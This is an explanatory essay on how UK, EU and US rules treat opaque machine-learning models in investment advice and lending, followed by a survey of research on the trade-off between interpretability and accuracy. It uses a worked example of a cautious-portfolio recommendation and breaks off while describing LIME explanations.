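> You want to invest for at least ten years. You have owned share funds before, so you know they can lose a third of their value, and you told us you could accept that. We still recommend the cautious portfolio, because many clients in your position sold in the last market fall. Of our 250 clients aged 55 or over with less than six months' expenses in cash, 160 sold. You are 58 and have four months' expenses in cash. These figures don't include how you behaved in earlier falls, so please tell us if you held on. Your low savings also limit the loss you could bear, because an unexpected bill might force you to sell at a bad time. We expect the cautious portfolio to fall less in a crash and to grow more slowly.

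Now suppose the firm uses a network with the same two features but hundreds of units, too many for anyone to work through:

> You want to invest for at least ten years. You have owned share funds before, so you know they can lose a third of their value, and you told us you could accept that. We still recommend the cautious portfolio, because our computer model estimates a 71% chance that you would sell in a market fall. The model uses your age and your cash savings, and it has been right for about 80% of past clients. We cannot tell you how it combined them to reach that figure. Your low savings also limit the loss you could bear, because an unexpected bill might force you to sell at a bad time. We expect the cautious portfolio to fall less in a crash and grow more slowly.

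Both paragraphs cover the required headings. If the adviser crossed out everything about past clients and the model, both would still contain the same argument, that Maria has too little cash to risk a big loss. If that argument is enough to justify the cautious portfolio, he can explain the recommendation completely without explaining the network, and he might as well leave out the 71%.

If the adviser would have recommended the standard portfolio without the prediction, then the prediction is his real reason, and the second paragraph of the report is missing an explanation. Maria said she could accept a large fall, but the firm doesn't believe her and can't tell her why. A regulator might still accept this, since a tested model is some evidence about how she would behave, but an unhappy client would challenge this part of the report first.

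The first paragraph describes the tree accurately, but it has weaknesses too. Of those 250 clients, 90 did not sell, and nothing in the paragraph shows that Maria is unlike them. Its advantage is that she can dispute it before she moves any money. Describing the tree also doesn't justify the advice. A firm could send Maria the whole tree, with every question and leaf, and she would learn nothing about whether a cautious portfolio makes sense over ten years.

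### If Maria complains

Suppose shares rise by 60% over the next five years, and in 2031 Maria complains that the cautious portfolio cost her most of the gain. She must first complain to the firm, which has eight weeks to reply. If she isn't satisfied, she has six months to take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which charges her nothing and decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". The firm has to show that the advice was suitable given what it knew, or ought to have found out, in 2026, and the rise in the market doesn't by itself make the advice unsuitable.

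The firm needs records for this, and British firms must keep them for at least five years for MiFID business. But clients can generally complain up to six years after the event or, if later, three years after they should have realised they had cause to complain, so a cautious firm keeps its records longer. With the tree, the record can be a page showing three leaves and Maria's age and cash. With the network, the firm needs her inputs and the exact version that scored her, because it will probably have retrained the network several times since. If it saved only the score, it can't even show that the network produced it.

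If the firm saved everything and the old network gives 71% again, this proves that the adviser didn't invent the figure. But the ombudsman will want to know why the firm preferred it to Maria's own statement that she could accept a large fall. "The model was right for 80% of clients" is a weak answer, for the reasons in the last section, and it becomes weaker if her lawyer finds out that a second network gave 44%. Relying on an unexplained prediction probably exposes the firm most at this step, because someone outside the firm is now judging this one client's case.

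### What the firm and its managers answer for

The ombudsman looks at one client at a time, but the FCA also expects firms to monitor outcomes for all their clients. Under its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023 for products on sale, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, adds that they must act in good faith and avoid foreseeable harm. *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that firms should test their AI's output for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and document the testing. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms monitor customer outcomes. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), a small firm can use a few well-chosen indicators if it can show how it finds and deals with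 harm.

The outcomes of Maria's model can be hard to interpret. Suppose the firm moves every client with a prediction above 50% into the cautious portfolio, and only a quarter of them sell in the next crash. The portfolio may have kept the others calm, or they may never have been likely to sell, in which case they missed years of growth for nothing. The firm can't tell which from these clients alone, because it never sees what they would have done in the standard portfolio. It could learn more by comparing clients just above 50% with clients just below, who are nearly the same but stayed in the standard portfolio. This comparison works for a black box as well as for a readable model, and it would be better evidence for the FCA than any diagram of the network.

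A named person also has to answer for all this. Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The FCA can discipline a manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of her. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* reports that the FCA has consulted on whether to give one senior manager formal responsibility for AI. The Mills Review, an inquiry into AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, leaves both this regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. A manager presumably doesn't have to follow the network's arithmetic, but she would probably struggle to show that she took reasonable steps if she couldn't say what tests it passed, who approved it and what advisers do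 when a client disputes a prediction.

### Advisers in the EU and the United States

An adviser in the EU would follow almost the same steps, since the British rules come from the EU's. Under Article 54 of the EU regulation, the investment firm remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment even when an automated system does all or part of the advising.

In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, explained how these duties apply to AI. ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists lack of transparency, biased algorithms and poor data among the technology's risks. It asks firms to keep records of how they use AI, including data sources, algorithms and later changes. According to FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services*, the central point is that a firm's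 management body remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement is guidance on existing law and doesn't forbid black boxes.

In the United States, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which means they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. In a 2019 interpretation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said this includes a duty to understand the client's objectives and reasonably believe that the advice is in her best interest. Brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers fall instead under Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020. They need "a reasonable basis to believe" that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given factors such as her age, finances, needs and tolerance for risk.

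The American test resembles the British one, but the client gets less in writing. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it encouraged brokers to document the basis for some recommendations, particularly complex or risky ones, but did not require them to do so every time. A client like Maria in the United States might never receive a paragraph like either of those above. If she takes her broker to arbitration at FINRA, the industry's own regulator, the arbitrators normally explain their award only if both sides ask them to.

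In Regulatory Notice 24-09 of June 2024, its main guidance on the newest AI tools, FINRA reminds firms that its rules apply whatever technology they use, so they must supervise an AI tool whether they built it or bought it. The SEC had proposed going further in July 2023, with a rule on predictive data analytics that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. An example is a program that nudges customers to trade more because trading earns the firm money. Firms would have found it hard to check black boxes for such conflicts, because they can't examine how the models work. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Even if adopted, the rule would not have entitled Maria to an explanation of why a model predicted she would sell.

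### Lenders have to explain more

The law comes closer to requiring an explanation of the model when a lender turns someone down. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected applicant is entitled to the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give specific principal reasons. Telling the applicant that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

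A lender that used the 71% network to refuse Maria a loan would therefore have to find out which features counted most against her. Her financial adviser doesn't have to do this, because he can often justify his recommendation on other grounds. An automated refusal may have no other grounds, because the score is the decision, so the lender can hardly explain the refusal without explaining the score. But under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and may write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A notice reading "savings; age of accounts" could satisfy the rule and still give Maria less information than the tree's path does.

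The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons, and that a lender may not use a model for such decisions if it is too opaque for the lender to give them. In 2023 the bureau added that lenders can't just tick the nearest item on its sample form when the true reason is something else. Circulars explain how the bureau reads the law and create no duties of their own. The bureau has since turned against governing by guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. This should give lenders little reassurance, because the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act and Regulation B, and applicants can sue. A later section discusses whether the usual explanation tools can identify those reasons correctly.

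In Europe, the duty comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these provisions.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied the score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have to explain the score, and it didn't have the details that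 SCHUFA kept secret.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs secrecy against her right to know.

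These rulings probably don't help investment clients much. Maria's adviser decides for himself what to recommend, and she can refuse. If he followed the network every time without thinking, a lawyer could argue that he draws strongly on it, but she would still have to show that advice she was free to ignore affected her as significantly as a refused loan. British courts need not follow either ruling, but British data protection law imposes similar duties. According to Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, people facing a significant automated decision can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. A 2025 Act rewrites the article that contains these safeguards.

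Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can also ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, along with the main elements of the decision. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not investment advice. It originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Until the rules that define high-risk systems start, Article 86 has little to apply to and probably won't be much use to borrowers.

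### When the firm bought the model

Most advice firms would buy a risk-profiling tool from a vendor rather than train their own network. The vendor may refuse to reveal how the tool works, but the firm must still meet its suitability duties. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the FCA's view that firms remain responsible for third-party AI services. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) describes the regulator's concern that firms depend too heavily on these suppliers.

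A bought-in model can be harder to defend than a complicated one built in-house. The firm's own staff could retrain their network, notice that Maria's prediction fell to 44%, and treat her as an uncertain case. With a secret model, they can only enter clients' data and see the predictions. They may not know whether the vendor trained it on people like their clients, or like Maria in particular. This matters because the rule requires firms to identify a tool's limitations. If the vendor updates the model every month and deletes the old versions, the firm may also be unable to reproduce Maria's 71% prediction when she complains.

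Many firms seem to be in this position. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete understanding. Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* highlights how common partial understanding was. Partial understanding can be enough for a tool that sorts emails, but a firm whose tool moves clients between portfolios needs a contract that gives it at least the list of features, test results for different groups of clients, warning of changes, and access to old versions. If the vendor refuses all of this, the firm has little to show the FCA beyond the vendor's assurances.

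In the SCHUFA case, too, one company had the information and another had the duty, and the Court of Justice responded by putting duties on the credit agency. British financial regulators cannot impose duties directly on a software vendor they don't regulate, so they press the advice firm instead. TheCityUK, a finance industry trade body, responded to the Mills Review with *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, which asks for clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply when part of the supply chain is outside regulation.

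### How much guidance do firms have?

The FCA has decided against special rules for AI. Its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, told Professional Adviser that it would not press for new legislation either (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). Firms therefore avoid a second set of rules, but they have found it hard to work out what the existing ones mean for AI. Early in 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year.

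The result, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October 2026. It collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, its contact with firms and the schemes in which it helps firms test AI. The examples introduce no new requirements. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, whose analysis appears in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), they focus on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, on governance and accountability, and on operational resilience. They include testing results across groups of customers, deciding who is responsible for a system and preparing for it to fail. For Maria's firm, this means checking whether the network is less accurate for older clients and making a specific person responsible for acting if it is.

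In June the regulator had also promised examples on explainability, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026), but explainability isn't one of the three main areas in October. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. Other lawyers, quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, warn that the FCA is ready to act on failings it has found at more than 200 companies. A firm could then face enforcement over a standard it had reasonable difficulty identifying. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that a further statement in November, on AI agents, again left the duties with firms and their senior managers.

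The industry disagrees on the remedy. Some of TheCityUK's members want non-binding worked scenarios, while others want the FCA to clarify the rules only where firms can define a problem and support it with evidence. The second view has some merit, because a firm might satisfy a rule that every model must be "explainable" just by sending Maria a long list of inputs. The suitability rules are also less vague than critics suggest, since they specify which facts to collect, what the report must cover and when a switch needs a cost-benefit case.

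The rules give no guidance where Maria's adviser most needs it. They set no minimum accuracy for a prediction, and they don't cover the case in which an equally accurate model would have led to different advice. A firm that used the 71% figure, knew about the 44% figure and recorded why it still thought the cautious portfolio was right for Maria would have a respectable argument that its basis was reasonable. If it had never retrained the network, it would have to argue that it had no reason to check for a different prediction.

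## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

Maria's firm could avoid many of these difficulties by relying on the tree, but it would make more mistakes. The tree is right for 770 of the 1,000 past clients and the network for about 800. Researchers have argued for 25 years over whether readable models have to be less accurate and, if so, by how much.

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case that interpretable models give up accuracy. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) urged his colleagues to stop depending on simple formulas alone and to adopt a wider set of tools. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. His main evidence came from trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but a B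 for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. Breiman advised people to aim for accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards.

Many people in finance assume that interpretable models must be less accurate. *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management*, a University of Strathclyde white paper (Bowden, Cummins and colleagues, 2024), calls the trade-off between performance and explainability "inevitable". It relies on a chart from another article, which places linear and rule-based models at one end, as the easiest to explain and the least accurate, and deep learning (networks with many layers) at the other.

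In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin objects to an earlier chart of this kind, published by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The chart wasn't drawn from data, and its axes had no units. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and argues that on tabular data with meaningful features, boosted trees and networks often do no better than much simpler models. This claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. She denies that a trade-off is necessary, while Breiman claimed only that there is generally one.

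Breiman and Rudin also mean different things by a simple model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, thinks Breiman meant linear models and the trees produced by CART, his 1984 program, which chooses questions greedily as Maria's firm did. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature, and trees that a computer has optimised as a whole. She finds a linear model far too restrictive because it forces predicted risk to rise or fall with age at the same rate throughout life.

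Breiman's own results give her some support. He compared single trees with random forests on ten datasets, including these:

| Task | Errors, single tree | Errors, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Type of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

The forest makes about a quarter as many mistakes as the tree on letters but hardly improves on it for diabetes. A better model can keep removing mistakes on letters because each picture shows one definite letter. But two people with the same test results may differ in whether they have diabetes, and no model can remove the mistakes this causes. The glass data fit this explanation less well, because the forest gets 22% wrong and still beats the tree by eight percentage points. Some of the trees were also too large to read, since a tree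 that recognises 26 letters needs at least 26 leaves.

### What a gain of 0.01 is worth

Studies of credit usually report AUC, the chance that a model gives a random borrower who defaulted a higher predicted risk than a random borrower who repaid. Suppose two borrowers defaulted, with predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three repaid, with predicted risks of 40%, 20% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. The first defaulter ranks above all three repayers and the second above two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, halving all of them would leave it at 0.83 even if the probabilities were then much too low. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that a model is calibrated.

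Maria's tree can be scored in the same way, with a tie counting as half. The 300 clients who sold and the 700 who did not form 210,000 pairs. The tree ranks 128,800 of them correctly and ties on 61,400:

AUC = (128,800 + 61,400/2)/210,000 ≈ 0.76

The tree has so many ties because its three leaves give only three different predictions. A network gives almost every client a different score, so it can gain AUC by ordering clients who share a leaf of the tree, even when the new order changes nobody's portfolio.

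Without the split on age, the tree uses only cash, and its AUC falls by 0.02 to about 0.74. Maria's prediction drops from 64% to 55%, and she still gets the cautious portfolio. The prediction for a 45-year-old with the same savings rises from 40% to 55%, which moves him to the cautious portfolio. Of the 150 clients like him, the full tree is right about the 90 who did not sell and the shorter tree is right about the 60 who did, so improving a model can still make it wrong about some clients it used to get right.

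A lender can estimate the monetary value of a smaller gain in accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them would default, and the lender refuses the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted risk. If the scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.75 catches about 495 of the defaulters and one with an AUC of 0.76 catches about 510. The better model also accepts 15 more people who will repay. If a default costs £5,000 and a repaid loan earns £500, the gain is 15 × £5,500 = £82,500, or about £8 per applicant. A bank with a million applicants would pay a team of analysts to find that gain, but an advice firm with 1,000 clients probably would not.

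### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that fit the data about equally well. Breiman borrowed the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as:

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

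F contains all the models we are considering, such as every tree up to a certain depth. L(f) is the error of model f on the training records, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error we are willing to accept. Suppose Maria's three-leaf tree has the lowest error, with 230 mistakes in 1,000 records. If θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree with at most 240 mistakes. The tree that uses only cash makes 260, so it belongs to the set only if θ is at least 0.03.

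If the set of models is large and varied, some of them are probably simple. A set that contains every model whose predictions are within some distance of a complicated curve also contains smoother versions of that curve, and one of those may be simple enough to read.

The set tends to be large when the outcome depends heavily on chance. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why in four steps. First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong for 10% of cases and chance then reverses a fifth of the outcomes, its error rate e rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the variance of its errors, e(1 − e), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

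Second, the higher variance makes success on the training records a worse guide to success on new cases. The main term in the researchers' bound on the gap between the two grows with √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance and n the number of records, so doubling the variance raises that term as much as halving the number of records. Third, analysts notice the problem when they test on cases they held back, and they switch to simpler models. When the team added noise to four real datasets, the standard test for choosing a decision tree's depth led to shallower trees. Fourth, a larger share of the models in a simpler class are close to the best, so an even simpler model may do well enough. The team observed this larger share in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

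Panic selling looks like a suitable case for an interpretable model, because whether a client sells depends on her job, her husband's opinion and what she reads that week, and a firm records none of these.

Rudin states that the argument requires the outcome to be noisy enough and the simpler class of models to be able to approximate the more complex one. Image recognition fails the first condition, which is why she accepts that huge networks have transformed that field. The second condition could fail for Maria's firm if selling depended on a combination of twenty features. Two questions about cash and age could not reproduce such a pattern, even if many complicated models did.

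The argument also shows only that a good simple model probably exists, and finding it may take a lot of computing. Rudin makes this point against Breiman, who concluded from CART's results that trees in general predict only moderately well. If a firm's standard software builds a poor tree, a better one may still exist, but the firm can't give it to clients until someone finds it. And "about equally good" means worse by up to θ, a difference that a lender that profits from every fraction of a point may reasonably refuse to accept.

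The reasoning also fails when someone tries to imitate a black box that a firm has already chosen. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that approximating a chosen model generally means trading accuracy for interpretability, while fitting noisy outcomes does not. Past clients like Maria sometimes sold and sometimes held on, so many models fit their behaviour about equally well. But the network gives her 71% every time, and a simple copy has to reproduce every detail of its formula.

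Kumar shows that imitation can also be difficult in the other direction, when a network with one hidden layer has to reproduce a tree. The measure of difficulty is, roughly, how sharply the network's score has to bend. Maria's tree, for example, jumps 24 points at age 55. If the network's score climbs those 24 points over a year, its slope is 0.24, so it bends up by 0.24 and then down by 0.24, a total of 0.48. If it climbs over a month, the total is 5.76, and the total grows without limit as the climb approaches a true jump. With several features, the total is generally infinite even for the gradual climb.

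But a network of finite complexity can match the tree's yes-or-no decisions exactly, because its score only has to cross the cut-off in the right places. So whether one model can replace another depends on whether the firm needs only a decision or also a trustworthy probability. Kumar tested this on artificial data in which the positive cases fill neat boxes, so the results don't show how much the difference matters for real clients.

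### Credit

In the best-known contest over this question, held in 2018, the American credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead. By her account, interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data, and the team's model won the FICO Recognition Prize. This evidence comes from one dataset and one contestant's account. The dataset's features were also ready-made summaries of people's credit reports, and Rudin would expect simple models to do well on data of that kind.

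Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, testing 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. The newest methods were tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial ones. A lender gives the network its past loans and new applicants, and with no further training the network predicts who will default. It is an extreme black box because each prediction depends on all the past loans as well as the network's weights.

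The table gives the average AUC on the full data and in two experiments on subsets of the datasets. In one, the team cut each dataset to 750 loans, and in the other, it removed defaulters until only one loan in 400 had defaulted.

| Model | Full data | 750 loans | Very rare defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.718 |
| CatBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
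| Plain neural network | 0.740 | – | – |
| Random forest | 0.739 | – | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.689 |

The Strathclyde chart has the order partly wrong for this task, since a plain network did worse than boosted trees. But logistic regression, the only model here that a person might read, did trail boosted trees by 0.035 and the foundation model by almost 0.05 on the full data. For the invented lender above, a gap of 0.035 means missing about 50 more of the 1,000 defaulters.

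A lender probably doesn't have to give up this much accuracy. The 33 methods included neither a single small tree nor an additive model with curves, the models Rudin recommends. Baesens and colleagues also cite several studies in which interpretable methods lost little or no accuracy. In some of the datasets, even the logistic regression was unreadable. When more than 99 features remained after cleaning, the team combined them mathematically into at most 99 new ones before fitting any model, so nobody could explain to a borrower what her value on one of them means.

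The gap also depends heavily on how much data a lender has. With 750 loans, boosted trees beat logistic regression by only 0.004, and when defaults were very rare they lost to it. Maria's firm has records of 1,000 clients, so the 750-loan result fits its situation better than the full benchmark does. But the foundation model, TabPFN-3, kept its lead in both experiments. Rudin wrote in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees on 13 of the 14 datasets and logistic regression on all 14, which seems to contradict that claim, although its typical lead over boosted trees was modest, at about 0.01.

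In one analysis, Baesens and colleagues treat two models as practically equivalent if their AUCs are within 0.01 of each other. They estimate a 57% chance that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost by more than that margin, and a 43% chance that the two are equivalent. They put the chance that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression by the same standard at 87%. A separate test, which compared only the models' rankings on each dataset, could not distinguish boosted trees from logistic regression, but with 14 datasets it could easily miss a real difference.

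The most accurate model, TabPFN-3, also gave the least trustworthy probabilities, at least on average. It underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. CatBoost's average error was about as large in the opposite direction, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. A lender can correct such errors with a further calculation, but an adviser who quotes 71% to a client needs to know that this has been done.

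The gap was much wider for a related task, predicting how much of a loan the lender will lose if the borrower defaults. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. TabPFN-3 reached 0.537, boosted trees 0.487 and linear regression 0.343. These losses tend to cluster near zero and near the full loan amount, which a straight line fits badly. The result is good evidence that linear models can give up a lot of accuracy, even on noisy financial tables. It doesn't show how much accuracy an interpretable model with curves or steps would give up.

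### Trees that nobody can read

Outside credit, most comparisons have set boosted trees against neural networks. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux asked why tree-based models still outperformed deep learning on typical tables, and Shwartz-Ziv and Armon reached a similar conclusion. According to Baesens and colleagues, boosted trees often predicted better and needed less computing and tuning. In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues compared 19 methods on 176 datasets and found that on many of them, the difference between boosted trees and neural networks was negligible or mattered less than light tuning of the boosted trees. In the first results from TabArena, a continually updated benchmark introduced in 2025, neural networks had caught up when they had plenty of computing time and several were combined, and foundation models did best on small datasets.

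The trees that beat networks in these studies were boosted trees, which Maria's adviser can't read aloud to her any more than he can a network. The results can help him choose between black boxes, but they don't show how accurate a tree with three leaves would be.

Rudin's examples bear more directly on that question. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used by courts, needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. On records from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this result doesn't show that simple rules can match the best machine learning. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending no better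 than interpretable ones, and these are stronger evidence for her view.

### Share returns

Share prices are among the noisiest things to predict, so by Rudin's argument simple models should do well, but the evidence is mixed. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), whose work Bowden and colleagues summarise, used monthly data on nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016. A linear model with three inputs had an R² of 0.16% on months outside its training data, compared with 0.34% for boosted trees and 0.40% for a neural network with three hidden layers. A linear model with all the inputs, more than 900, did far worse than forecasting zero return for every share.

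The three-feature model therefore beat a much larger one of the same type, as the argument from noise would predict, but the network more than doubled the three-feature model's score. The network still left 99.6% of the variation unexplained. An investor who holds thousands of shares can profit from such a weak signal because the errors partly cancel out, and Bowden and colleagues report large gains for strategies based on these predictions. A client who asks why one fund fell last month would learn almost nothing from such a signal. The study did not include a single readable tree either.

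In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou went further and argued that forecasts of the whole market can keep improving as a model grows, even when it has far more parameters than there are months of data. In their main example, they expanded 15 market indicators into as many as 12,000 features and trained on 12 months at a time. Nagel disputed this in 2025. He showed that with so few months, the forecast is close to a weighted average of the past year's returns, with more weight on recent months, and that the strategy invests less when markets are volatile. Traders have known this strategy for decades, and it happened to do well in the period studied. Kelly and Malamud have replied, defending both their theory and their evidence.

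If Nagel is right, a rule of one or two sentences could have done roughly what the 12,000 features did. The dispute matters less for Maria than it may seem, because her adviser is predicting what she will do, which he couldn't learn from a model that forecasts the market.

### Do the gaps last?

Baesens and colleagues tested their models by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of a dataset and testing on the rest. The test borrowers therefore came from the same lenders as the training borrowers, and mostly from the same years. In practice, a lender trains on past loans and has to predict future ones, perhaps in a recession. The team calls for tests on later periods and other institutions. Until someone runs them, we won't know whether the gap of 0.035, measured under favourable conditions, would shrink, grow or change sign.

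The statistician David Hand argued in 2006 that small gains from sophisticated models often vanish in practice because populations change. Part of a flexible model's advantage can also come from shortcuts. Rudin describes a network for reading chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of x-ray machine. That clue helps when the network is tested at the same hospital but may fail at another. Simple models can use shortcuts too. In the invented data where insecure jobs made people sell, Maria's tree used low savings as a stand-in for job insecurity, and it would stop working if people with insecure jobs began to save more. But an adviser can see that the tree relies on savings and ask whether the connection still holds.

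Mistakes in the records have a different effect. Suppose that a share α of the clients recorded as sellers did not really sell, that a share β of the others did, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the model's scores. Then:

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If both shares are 10%, a true gap of 0.035 between two models appears as 0.028. Bad records can therefore make a simple model look closer to a complex one than it is. A firm that finds no gap should check its data before concluding that the simple model performs as well.

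A small firm also has trouble measuring the gap between two models. For 300 sellers, 700 others and an AUC of 0.76, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.018. Testing both models on the same clients cancels part of this uncertainty, but a difference of 0.01 would still be hard to distinguish from chance. At Maria's firm, the tree's 770 correct answers come from the same clients it was trained on. If the network's 800 do too, its lead is weak evidence that it would predict better for new clients, since a more flexible model nearly always fits its own training records better. The firm should hold back some clients, train both models on the rest and compare them on the clients it held back.

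Readable models have a further advantage that benchmarks don't measure. Benchmarks keep the data fixed, but analysts in a real project can correct the data when a model's output looks odd. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using typed repair tickets and electrical cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. The team showed its logistic regressions to the power company's engineers and, from their comments, found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Correcting these improved the predictions by more than any change of method had, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones with few features.

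## Can an explanation added afterwards justify a black-box prediction?

A firm whose network is clearly more accurate than any model its staff can read may keep the network and add post hoc explanations. The four common kinds are a local approximation of the model, the smallest change that would have altered the result, a simpler copy of the model, and a division of the prediction among the features. Maria would get a different account of her 71% from each, mostly because each is an answer to a different question.

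### Three explanations that can be checked by hand

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a model near one client with a weighted sum. To explain Maria's prediction, the program makes up thousands of clients by randomly varying her cash and age, and runs the network on each of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the network's predictions, counting the made-up clients most like Maria most heavily. For the two-unit network, if all of them are very close to her, the result is roughly:

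prediction ≈ 71% − 10 points per extra month of cash + 3.4 points per extra year of age

For a client of Maria's age with five months' cash, LIME's linear approximation gives 61%, and the network gives 60%. The approximation is poor for clients who differ more from Maria. For a 45-year-old with her savings, it gives 27% while the network gives 40%, because one of the network's two units is switched off for clients that young. Whoever runs LIME decides how widely to spread the made-up clients, and a wider spread would give different slopes. The slopes also don't settle which feature matters more. A month of cash moves the prediction three times as far as a year of age, but the network's own scales measure cash in steps of six months and age in steps of 20 years, and on those scales a step of age moves the prediction slightly further than a step of cash.

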